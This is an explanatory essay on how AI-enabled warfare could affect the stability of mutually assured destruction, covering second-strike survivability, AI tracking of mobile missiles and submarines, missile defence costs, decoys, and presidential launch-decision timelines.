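# AI-Enabled Warfare and the Stability of Mutually Assured Destruction

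## What mutually assured destruction is and what makes it stable

Mutually assured destruction (MAD) exists when each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Neither gains by attacking, because the victim could still retaliate. The idea took shape in the United States during the 1950s, when both superpowers were building nuclear bombers and missiles that a surprise attack might have destroyed on the ground.

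Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, advise commanders, attack computer networks and steer weapons, with or without a person approving each act. The term AI-enabled warfare covers all these uses. Some of them affect the conditions MAD depends on, above all how many weapons would survive an attack and how long leaders have to think before ordering retaliation.

### How the threat of retaliation prevents war

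MAD depends less on the size of each country's arsenal than on its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could be used to retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that to deter an attack, a country must be able to strike back afterward. He noted that a country with enough bombs to ruin its enemy in a first strike may have almost nothing left if it is attacked first.

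A government can deter an attack by building defences so strong that the attack looks hopeless, which strategists call deterrence by denial. It can also leave the attack possible but threaten terrible harm in return, which is deterrence by punishment. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz distinguished the two in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), though he reserved the word "deterrence" for punishment and called denial "defence". On his account, a purely deterrent force provides no defence. Second-strike nuclear forces deter by punishment, and under MAD each side deters the other in this way.

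An attacker's best hope is a counterforce strike, which targets the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. The attacker escapes retaliation if the strike destroys every weapon, but if a few dozen survive, it loses a few dozen cities to an enemy that had not been attacking anyone. In that case, the attacker would have done better to wait. Both sides can reason this way, so both wait.

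If each side could disarm the other by striking first, they would be in a position that Wohlstetter compared to a gun duel in a Western, in which the man who hesitates dies. Michael Gerson, in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), shows how the economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of war on that picture. Each government might fear that the other, out of the same fear, will strike first. The result could be a pre-emptive attack, a strike made in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent, even though neither country wanted war. Schelling concluded that a balance is stable because neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first, not because the two sides have equal numbers of weapons.

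Mutually assured destruction required populations to stay exposed and missiles to stay safe, which sounds perverse. Schelling called a weapon "good" if it could only hurt people and could not damage the other side's striking force. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson, he recalls Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, telling the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union making its retaliatory forces invulnerable. When some senators wondered why he did not prefer an enemy he could disarm, McNamara answered that the Soviets would never think of attacking unless they believed themselves open to attack. The same reasoning lay behind the treaty banning missile defences, since a shield is most useful to a country that has fired first and needs to stop only the enemy's remaining missiles.

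A secure force removes the motive for pre-emption. It does less to discourage preventive attack, a strike made because the attacker expects the enemy to be stronger later. As Waltz noted, a country with nuclear weapons may be tempted to destroy a hostile country's arsenal while that arsenal is still small and exposed. MAD begins only after that period.

### Three kinds of stability

Writers on nuclear strategy use "stability" in several senses. First-strike stability is the absence of any advantage in striking first, even when war seems likely. It depends on hardware, specifically the hardness of missile silos, the accuracy of the missiles aimed at them, and the effectiveness of interceptors. Cold War analysts could quantify all of these and built models of nuclear exchanges to see whether either side did better by attacking than by waiting.

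Crisis stability is the tendency of a confrontation to end without war because neither side feels pressure to act immediately. The physicist James Acton, in another chapter of Colby and Gerson, treats first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because panic, bad advice, misread signals and broken communications can push a leader to fire regardless of what the models predict. Arms-race stability concerns slower decisions. It exists when neither side has reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal out of fear that its opponent would gain from using nuclear weapons first in a future crisis.

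A hypothetical case shows how one kind of stability can fail while another holds. Two countries each keep missile submarines that the other cannot find, so neither can disarm the other and first-strike stability is as strong as it can be. They then fight a war with conventional weapons. A bombing raid destroys one country's early-warning radars, and its leader becomes convinced that a nuclear attack will follow. A disarming strike is still impossible, but the leader might fire one or two warheads to frighten the enemy into stopping. Acton thought this kind of limited use much more likely than a large strike against the enemy's forces. Crisis stability has then failed even though first-strike stability remains. If both governments also suspect that submarines will become easy to find within ten years, and build more missiles as insurance, arms-race stability has failed too.

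None of the three rules out a war that somebody wants. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, defines a stable situation as one in which war should occur only if it is deliberate, because at least one side sees no other way to protect its core interests. Nuclear use can also be deliberate. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, point out that a government losing a conventional war to a stronger enemy may have more to fear from holding back than from escalating, particularly if defeat means prison or death for its leaders. NATO planned from the mid-1960s to escalate to nuclear weapons if Soviet armies were overrunning Europe. AI could therefore make nuclear use more likely even if it left MAD intact, by making one side's conventional victory faster and more complete.

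### Whether the balance looks after itself

Scholars have disagreed for more than sixty years about how much effort it takes to maintain MAD. Waltz thought it takes little. He argued that governments blunder into conventional wars because they misjudge their chances, and even the loser usually expects to survive. Nuclear war requires no such fine judgement. He wrote that once the question is whether the country will lose two cities or ten, leaders stop thinking about running risks and look for ways to avoid them. He also thought new technology does not easily upset the balance, because missiles only have to survive other missiles, which is much simpler than fighting them. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest, quotes his later, stronger claim that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one".

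Robert Jervis, another political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that military superiority loses most of its use once both sides have second-strike forces, because even the stronger side cannot protect its cities.

Wohlstetter had disputed an earlier version of this claim by the journalist Richard Rovere, who wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. He put the chance of any one of the bombers surviving a massed attack at about one in a million, even if they were dispersed to ten places and kept in shelters that could withstand a blast almost up to the edge of the crater.

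His larger argument was that retaliation has to clear six hurdles. The force must

1. operate steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents;
2. survive the attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory;
5. get through the enemy's defences;
6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

In a made-up example, each weapon has an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and the hurdles are independent. About 33 weapons in every hundred would then destroy their targets. If the chance of surviving the first strike fell to 10 per cent and the others stayed the same, about four would. An enemy can choose which hurdle to raise. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles would raise the second hurdle, and an attack on the nuclear command system (the sensors, communications, people and procedures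 through which a government detects an attack and orders nuclear use) would raise the third.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have updated Wohlstetter's case. In 2006 they modelled a hypothetical American first strike on Russia, the hardest case for their claim. By their account, the same kind of model that had once demonstrated stalemate now suggested that the strike could destroy even Russia's large arsenal, mainly because weapons had become more accurate. Their policy brief for the journal International Security, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by the time they wrote. Arsenals had also shrunk, which left fewer targets. They concluded in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that deterrence is "neither automatic nor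 permanent", which would explain why nuclear powers keep competing as if their security were still in doubt, even though MAD by itself gives them little reason to.

These results come from unclassified models and describe what a strike might achieve if it went well. Lieber and Press accept that a country with enough time and motivation can still make its forces much harder to destroy, though they think weaker states will struggle to do so. The two camps therefore agree on the facts more than their titles suggest, and disagree mainly about how sure an attacker would need to be. A chapter on arms control from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, reports the optimists' answer that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small probability of retaliation is enough. That is persuasive in peacetime, when no sane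 government would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing its capital for something it doesn't urgently need. It is less persuasive in a crisis, when a leader who believes an attack is coming anyway compares a one-in-ten chance of losing the capital after striking first with the near certainty of losing it by waiting. Wohlstetter's worry is most serious in that situation, and a technology could do harm by changing what leaders believe about the survivability of arsenals, even if it changed their actual survivability little.

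### The arsenals of 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, some 130 more than a year before, and about 4,012 of those were on missiles or at bomber bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States still own around 83 per cent of all usable warheads. China's stockpile grew from 600 to roughly 620 warheads in a year, and Kristensen and Korda expect it to keep growing for a decade. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States.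 It has kept most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, but perhaps 34 are now with operational forces, which Kristensen and Korda interpret as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Its expiry also ended the official declarations that outsiders could use to check the numbers.

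### Two questions about AI

Whether AI strengthens or weakens MAD can mean two different questions. The first is whether nuclear deterrence becomes less stable when armed forces use AI to search for enemy missiles, give early warning, and help advise a president. The second is whether AI forces that threaten each other would balance as nuclear forces do. For instance, two countries might each have automated means of wrecking the other's power grids and armies, and each might hold back for fear of retaliation. The two questions can have different answers, since AI could destabilize the nuclear balance while forming a stable one of its own, or the reverse.

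*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to hand risky tasks to machines to gain time. The nuclear powers least confident in their forces would then be the most likely to take that risk. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, doubts that Waltz's easy calculations still hold once AI is involved. They assume that both sides understand a threat in the same way, and she argues that Russia's idea of deterrence, with its deliberate ambiguity and early escalation, already differs from the Western one. Software built on either idea could misread the other side even while working as designed. Neither work rests on observed cases, because there are hardly any. All nuclear command systems are surrounded by secrecy, and Kristensen and Korda can only report the common assumption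 that AI so far does supporting work such as maintenance and training and is not used in launch decisions.

A balance between AI forces has no track record, so the sensible way to judge it is to compare its threats with nuclear ones. Five properties matter for the comparison.

A threat's power to deter depends most obviously on how much it would destroy. Waltz estimates that a country stands to lose at least as many cities as the enemy can deliver warheads. Deterrence also depends on how certain the destruction is. A warhead that arrives will do its damage, but a computer attack may fail if the target has recently changed its software. Finally, the enemy must know about the threat beforehand. Satellites photograph missile silos and governments announce their tests, but a country that reveals a way into its rival's networks may lose that access the next day.

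The fourth property is how long people have to decide. A government with submarines at sea can wait out an attack, find out what happened and retaliate the following day. When Admiral Arleigh Burke was making the US Navy's case for them in the 1950s, he said that forces safe from surprise would "gain time to think". Weapons that act faster than a person can follow and approve might take that time away. The last property is whether anyone can stop an attack or undo it. No crew can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and the destruction of a city can't be undone. Some attacks by AI systems could perhaps be halted halfway or repaired afterwards, which would limit the damage but might also weaken the fear that keeps both sides from starting a war.

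## Whether AI can find and destroy retaliatory forces

A nuclear weapon can survive an attack because it sits behind thick concrete or because the enemy doesn't know where it is. Concrete protects less than it used to because warheads have become more accurate. The United States, Russia and China therefore keep many of their weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. These forces depend on concealment, which AI might threaten because it is good at finding faint patterns in more data than people could read.

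Geist and Lohn gave an early account of how AI that can find and destroy retaliatory forces could undermine MAD in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). The RAND Corporation had held three workshops with nuclear specialists and AI researchers the year before. Geist and Lohn noted that armed forces had wanted such tools for decades. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. AI was too weak for this then, but Geist and Lohn thought that even gradual progress with newer methods might be enough.

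The argument that AI could end MAD has three premises:

1. AI can merge data from many sensors well enough to show where every mobile missile and submarine is.
2. The attacker can use that knowledge to destroy all of them at nearly the same moment, or can shoot down the few missiles that survive.
3. A leader would trust the result enough to give the order.

Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, makes a bolder version of the argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that cost, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike infeasible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do enough engineering work to make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country but not for its rival. The leader could then afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in numbers that nobody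 has considered practical.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think deterrence will probably survive. They argued in Foreign Affairs and in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker would have to do several very hard things perfectly and at the same time, against an enemy with strong reasons to make each one harder.

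### Missiles on trucks

Crews hide mobile launchers under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or beneath cloud. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) drew on the wars in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* and found that this kind of hiding worked particularly well for long-range mobile missiles.

The premise that AI can find and destroy retaliatory forces is more plausible for truck-mounted missiles than for submarines. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers plenty of pictures for training recognition software. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes, can image launchers at night and through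 cloud, and Pimpale expects a large constellation of them to cover the whole world almost continuously.

The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves away. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that tracking data must be accurate, cover the whole force and arrive in time to shape a strike. Suppose, for illustration, that a launcher can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a satellite sees it at the moment the attacker fires. A land-based missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover the circle. Attacking 200 launchers this way would take about 20,000 warheads, more than all nine nuclear states own.

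Pimpale estimates that a submarine firing from 2,000 kilometres away on a low, fast path could cut the flight time to about 10 minutes. The circle then shrinks to about 310 square kilometres, and the attacker needs 11 warheads per launcher, or 2,200 in all. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier, and updating a warhead's target in flight would shrink the circle much further. AI helps the attacker here mainly by reducing the delay between sighting a launcher and striking it.

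The defender can make the search harder. Doubling a launcher truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in, and four convincing decoys for every launcher multiply the number of targets by five. Lalwani cites work by the physicist Thomas MacDonald on simple measures like these, including netting stretched over roads, and on a more drastic one, shooting down the attacker's satellites in a crisis. None of these measures requires the defender to match the attacker's AI, so a large country with many launchers and long roads can stay ahead for some time. A small country such as North Korea has less room to do so, and FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes American programmes aimed at that kind of target.

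### Submarines at sea

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly rely on sound to find submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean is full of other noise. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), nuclear-powered submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has detected the other. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open water. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to hear, so both navies keep them near home in "bastions", areas of sea where aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines protect them.

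Predictions that the oceans will become "transparent" are common. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that missile submarines might be unable to escape future detection methods. The engineer David Stupples, cited in Asia Times, thinks transparency could arrive in the mid-2030s. The same article reports Chinese claims that a sensor network could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. It also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, who replied that this would require many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a large stock of data on how each target sounds. China has also announced a magnetic sensor carried by drones and a way of tracking faint magnetic traces in submarine wakes. The defence news site 19FortyFive considers both tools emerging rather than proven.

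The most thorough public test of these claims is *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), a survey by a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sanchez reviewed the technologies most often debated and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection. He expects the gain to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

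Sanchez's findings conflict directly with Pimpale's plan to find submarines from orbit. Pimpale wants to use radar satellites to spot the wakes of moving submarines, and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, to find even stationary ones as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. In a talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez argued that both methods would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. A rough calculation suggests why LiDAR is so difficult. If water halves the strength of a laser beam every 20 metres, a round trip to a depth of 200 metres halves it twenty times, leaving about a millionth of the light before accounting for scattering or how little the hull reflects. Sanchez also dismissed quantum sensors, arguing that they don't address whatever currently limits detection.

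Physicists have also considered detecting submarines by the antineutrinos their reactors emit. These particles pass through almost anything, so a crew cannot block them. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied the idea during the Cold War and reached a rather negative conclusion. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the question because detectors have improved and more countries are sending nuclear missiles to sea, though it accepts JASON's basic framework as sound.

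AI can extract more information from sonar recordings, but it can't recover what noise has destroyed. Detection software also has to balance missed submarines against false alarms. Suppose a network searches 20 million square kilometres in squares of 100 square kilometres and gives a false alarm in one square out of a thousand. Each sweep would produce 200 false contacts and only a handful of real submarines. A stricter detection threshold would remove many of the false contacts, but it would also miss some of the submarines. Stefanick adds that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better signal processing, because submarines keep getting quieter.

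A detection is also useful only briefly, because a submarine moving at 5 knots, about 9 kilometres an hour, could be anywhere in an area of 150,000 square kilometres a day after a satellite spotted it. Pimpale accepts this and assigns continuous tracking to underwater drones, as does Baker (2024) in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*. Today's drones have limited endurance and cannot easily communicate without revealing themselves. They would also have to work in waters that Russia and China defend. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, report that both countries have filled their bastions with fixed and mobile sensors and can send aircraft and ships after anything the sensors detect. Better sensing might expose submarines far from home, but it also helps a country guard its submarines in nearby waters.

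The second premise, simultaneous destruction, is even harder to achieve at sea. Attack submarines have long been the main danger to Russian and Chinese missile submarines. The US Navy had 96 in its Atlantic and Pacific fleets in 1985, when it had one likely opponent. By 2022 it had 50, with two likely opponents and many other wartime tasks for the submarines. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond.

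The strongest evidence on the other side is historical. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Cote (2019) describes how the United States did this in great secrecy with arrays of underwater microphones, while the public theory of MAD assumed that the ocean hid every country's submarines equally well. A country can therefore lose much of its concealment without knowing it. According to Winter-Levy, though, the American advantage never came close to allowing a complete disarming strike. It also came more from sensors and geography than from clever analysis, and the Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines. Sanchez and Stefanick both rely on public information, so they can't rule out a similar secret capability today. They do show that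 it would have to depend on something better than the technologies named in the predictions.

### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike, but only if very few warheads survive. If interceptors can stop ten surviving warheads, the attacker doesn't need to find the last few missile trucks. A defence with an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead has about a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten. But one missile submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure, and the same defence would let through about 20 of those on average.

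The defence has to detect a launch, follow perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit them, all in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help predict trajectories and recognise decoys. But the recognition software would have to learn from data about enemy decoys, which the enemy controls. The enemy can alter its missile tests when it knows foreign sensors are watching, so that the software learns the wrong signs. Winter-Levy said in March 2026 that the United States was discussing a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

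Pimpale's answer is that AI could make interceptors cheaper. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the spending race, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile's cost stayed the same. He envisions tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, which would revive Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s American plan abandoned because of its cost. He says the United States is already pursuing this with Golden Dome, its current missile defence programme.

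Pimpale's evidence that costs could fall tenfold is indirect. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the product. If AI made research and administration free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. Reaching a tenth would also require production to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects savings there too. Star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This evidence makes a large fall in costs believable, but a tenfold fall is near the top of what his figures can support.

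His comparison leaves out another cost of orbital interceptors. They circle the Earth, so only a small share are near a given launch site at any moment. If one in fifty is close enough to hit a missile soon after launch, an enemy who adds one missile at that site forces the defender to add fifty interceptors. At $100,000 each, the interceptors cost $5 million, compared with $1 million for the missile, so the defender is again spending more than the attacker.

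A country that lost hope of getting its missiles through defences could also deliver its weapons another way. In 2015 Russia revealed a nuclear-powered torpedo, then called Status-6 and now Poseidon, that would cross an ocean and steer around defences on its own. Geist and Lohn see it as a last-resort means of retaliation and an example of AI helping the country that feels vulnerable, while many people in the West took it for a doomsday machine.

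### Why the attacker needs near-certainty

An attacker who is very likely to destroy any given weapon can still be unlikely to destroy all of them. The table assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 submarines | 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 5 submarines | 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
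| 5 submarines | 99% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 200 launchers | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 launchers | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 200 launchers | 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each of five submarines at sea, the chance of sinking all five is about 59 per cent (0.9^5), so at least one survives 41 per cent of the time. If the chance of sinking each were 50 per cent, at least one would survive about 97 per cent of the time. An attack with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would still leave two on average. If the enemy had both forces, and the chance of sinking each submarine were 90 per cent, the attacker would have about an 8 per cent chance of destroying every submarine and launcher.

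In a real attack the outcomes would be correlated, because the same satellites, communications and software would guide all of it. In the extreme case, the tracking system either works and all five submarines sink, or fails and all five escape. If it works nine times in ten, each submarine still faces a 90 per cent chance of destruction and the average number of survivors is still half a submarine. However, the chance of destroying all five rises from 59 per cent, if outcomes were independent, to 90 per cent. A failed attack would leave all five submarines, whereas independent failures would usually leave only one. Correlation can therefore make a disarming strike look more tempting while making its failure much worse.

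They also make the odds harder to know. Suppose an attacker's system destroys 99 per cent of 200 launchers when it works properly, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that the enemy can fool it and save half of them. The average number of survivors rises from two to about seven, and five of those seven come from the case in which the system is fooled. Extra warheads would be little use in that case, since they would be aimed at the wrong places. Nobody could say with confidence whether the chance of being fooled is one in twenty, one in five or one in a thousand.

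An attacker could test part of the system in peacetime by practising on its own submarines, or by secretly following the enemy's and checking whether its tracks are accurate. It couldn't rehearse destroying a whole arsenal in a few minutes, against crews who know that a war has started and are using tactics they had held back for wartime. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the claim, believe that it would stay true until the warheads landed, and then risk the country's survival on it. The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders feared the public's reaction.

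Winter-Levy describes a long-standing disagreement about whether an attacker needs to destroy an entire arsenal. Most academic strategists think that destroying 90 per cent of it achieves nothing worthwhile, but the US government has long planned to limit the damage an enemy could do. For a government with that aim, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The academics' view is more convincing in peacetime than in a crisis, when a leader may already believe that an attack is coming. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield warheads could cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which he thinks would weaken the moral taboo on striking first. AI can therefore matter without making a perfect strike possible, as long as it makes damage limitation look worth attempting.

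### Deception

At one of RAND's workshops, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track enemy launchers. Another group disagreed. It included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves through the competition. This second group told RAND that almost any system that learns from data can be fooled by inputs designed to fool it, so the side being tracked would always have a way to protect itself.

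Geist has since argued, according to Lonergan (2025) in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", helping armed forces deceive more than it helps them see. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An army can use software to work out which heat, radar signal and pattern of movement will make a cheap truck look most like a launcher. The hider has the easier task, because the attacker has to remove all doubt about every weapon.

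The searcher can also use AI to expose decoys, and it can compare data from several kinds of sensor. A decoy that sounds like a submarine may not disturb the Earth's magnetic field like one. The outcome would then depend on how many signals the hider can imitate at once and how much that costs. A decoy that fools the enemy completely may also weaken deterrence, because an enemy confident that it has found everything is more likely to attack. Decoys can deter an attack only if the other government knows they exist and can't pick them out. A country might therefore do well to publicise its decoy programme while hiding the details.

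### What the fear of being disarmed does

Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilising, and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works. The country that owns it may not intend to attack, but its rival can't be sure of that.

Fear of better tracking has already led Russia towards weapons that are easier to find. After the Cold War, it planned to rely on mobile missiles and give up large silo-based missiles that carry several warheads each. Its leaders later doubted that mobile missiles would survive an American attack, so they invested in a new silo-based missile, Sarmat, and leaned towards launching while an attack was under way. A silo missile with several warheads is dangerous in a crisis because one incoming warhead could destroy all of them, so its owner will want to fire first.

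Most of the other ways to keep a second-strike force safe have drawbacks. Building more warheads prompts the rival to do the same. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Crews that keep radio silence to avoid interception are harder to control, and a government that fears losing contact may let junior commanders fire without further orders. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept these drawbacks. They think deterrence survives because countries will take such steps, and they describe the result as an expensive and frightening arms race. So first-strike stability may hold while arms-race stability fails, and some protective measures weaken crisis stability.

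A programme aimed at one country can also alarm others. When the United States looks for ways to find a small power's mobile missiles, Russia and China worry that the same methods will one day be used to find theirs. At sea, an ordinary hunt for Chinese attack submarines can look like a hunt for the missile submarines in the same waters. Stefanick cites advice to American planners that they might have to give up some conventional advantage to avoid this.

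A treaty could limit radar satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for weapons research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, since only its rival would gain. He cites past treaties, which required similar sacrifices from both sides. His argument is weaker if the leading country also fears a nervous rival with its missiles on high alert, because that fear is a good reason to want limits even while ahead.

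### If AI becomes far more capable

These estimates assume that technology advances slowly enough for the other side to respond. Some people expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) take seriously the claim that AI could find and destroy retaliatory forces, but they do not accept it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards and are not connected to any network, and that greater intelligence cannot change how a submarine's engine noise fades in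 churning seawater. They consider it a more open question whether attacks on the systems that transmit launch orders could succeed. They also warn against assuming that an AI could do anything, because that assumes the conclusion.

Winter-Levy compares how fast the leading country turns AI progress into military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, there may be a period in which it could disarm a rival. The danger depends greatly on how visible the progress is. Filling the sea with sensors or the sky with interceptors takes years, and rivals would notice. A sudden improvement in software that reads data the United States already collects might give no outward sign, so the victim would have no reason to build decoys or send more submarines to sea. This is the most serious route to a disarming strike, though it works only if existing sensors already record the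 signals the software needs. They may well do so for missile-carrying trucks, but Sanchez's results suggest that they mostly don't for quiet submarines in deep water.

Even then, the armed forces would have to test the software, persuade a leader to trust it and rewrite their plans, which normally takes much longer than the technical advance. If the victim found out, it could respond quickly and crudely. Goldstein and Salib imagine a weak state threatening to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, in the hope that the smoke would wreck the climate for everyone. Missile defences would be useless against that. Such measures would be extremely dangerous, but Goldstein and Salib expect that governments might turn to them if they believed the alternative was domination.

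Even if nuclear deterrence holds, a large lead in AI would still be a major advantage. Nuclear threats are believable only when a country's survival or something close to it is at stake, as the United States found when it could not use them to keep Russia out of Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with far better AI to win proxy wars and start more of them, while leaving alone any state that could still destroy its cities.

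## How fast a conflict between machines can escalate

Even nuclear forces that AI can't find need an order before they can retaliate, and a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to give it. People who warn that AI will speed up war can mean that weapons will arrive sooner, that forces will react to each other faster, or that governments will decide faster. AI affects each of these differently.

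A missile from the other side of the world would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast about 15, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). AI can't do much about these flight times, but it can delay detection of the attack. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, makes this claim about hypersonic gliders, which separate from a rocket and manoeuvre towards their targets. They fly little faster than intercontinental missiles, but AI-enabled guidance helps them steer around sensors, which by this account cuts the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

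That figure is too general. A glider is launched on a rocket, and infrared satellites can detect the rocket's exhaust. The defender loses mainly the later radar track that would confirm the attack and show where it was heading. A country with good satellites would know early that something was coming but learn late what it would hit. A country that relied on radar alone would lose much more warning.

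AI most affects how fast forces react to each other. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before circling American drones found them. AI Frontiers cites a military analysis that called this months-long war a "90-second war".

Governments decide more slowly than machines because someone has to wake the leader, explain the situation and answer questions. AI can speed up the analysis behind the decision. Whether it also shortens the time for the decision itself depends on the country's nuclear forces and its plans for using them.

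### The nuclear clock

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. The middle column of the table follows his timeline. The right-hand column is a rough calculation for a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight, using the fastest times in his 2018 article and assuming the president answers at once.

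| Step | Land-based missile: minutes after launch | Submarine missile: minutes after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams give a first assessment | by 4 | by 4 |
| Staff connect the president and advisers | 4–9 | almost no time |
| A commander briefs the president | 9–10 | 4–4.5 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 4.5–10 |
| The president's identity is confirmed and the order goes out | 17–20 | 10–12 |
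| Crews check the order and prepare to launch | 20–22 | 12–13 |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 13–15 |
| Enemy warheads begin to land | 27–30 | 15 |

The president has about seven minutes in one case and at most five and a half in the other. At the pace of the middle column, the steps before and after the president's deliberation take 20 minutes, longer than the submarine missile's whole flight, so the president would have no time to think unless everyone else worked much faster than planned. Blair reports that in some high-threat situations the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the president may have six minutes or less to decide.

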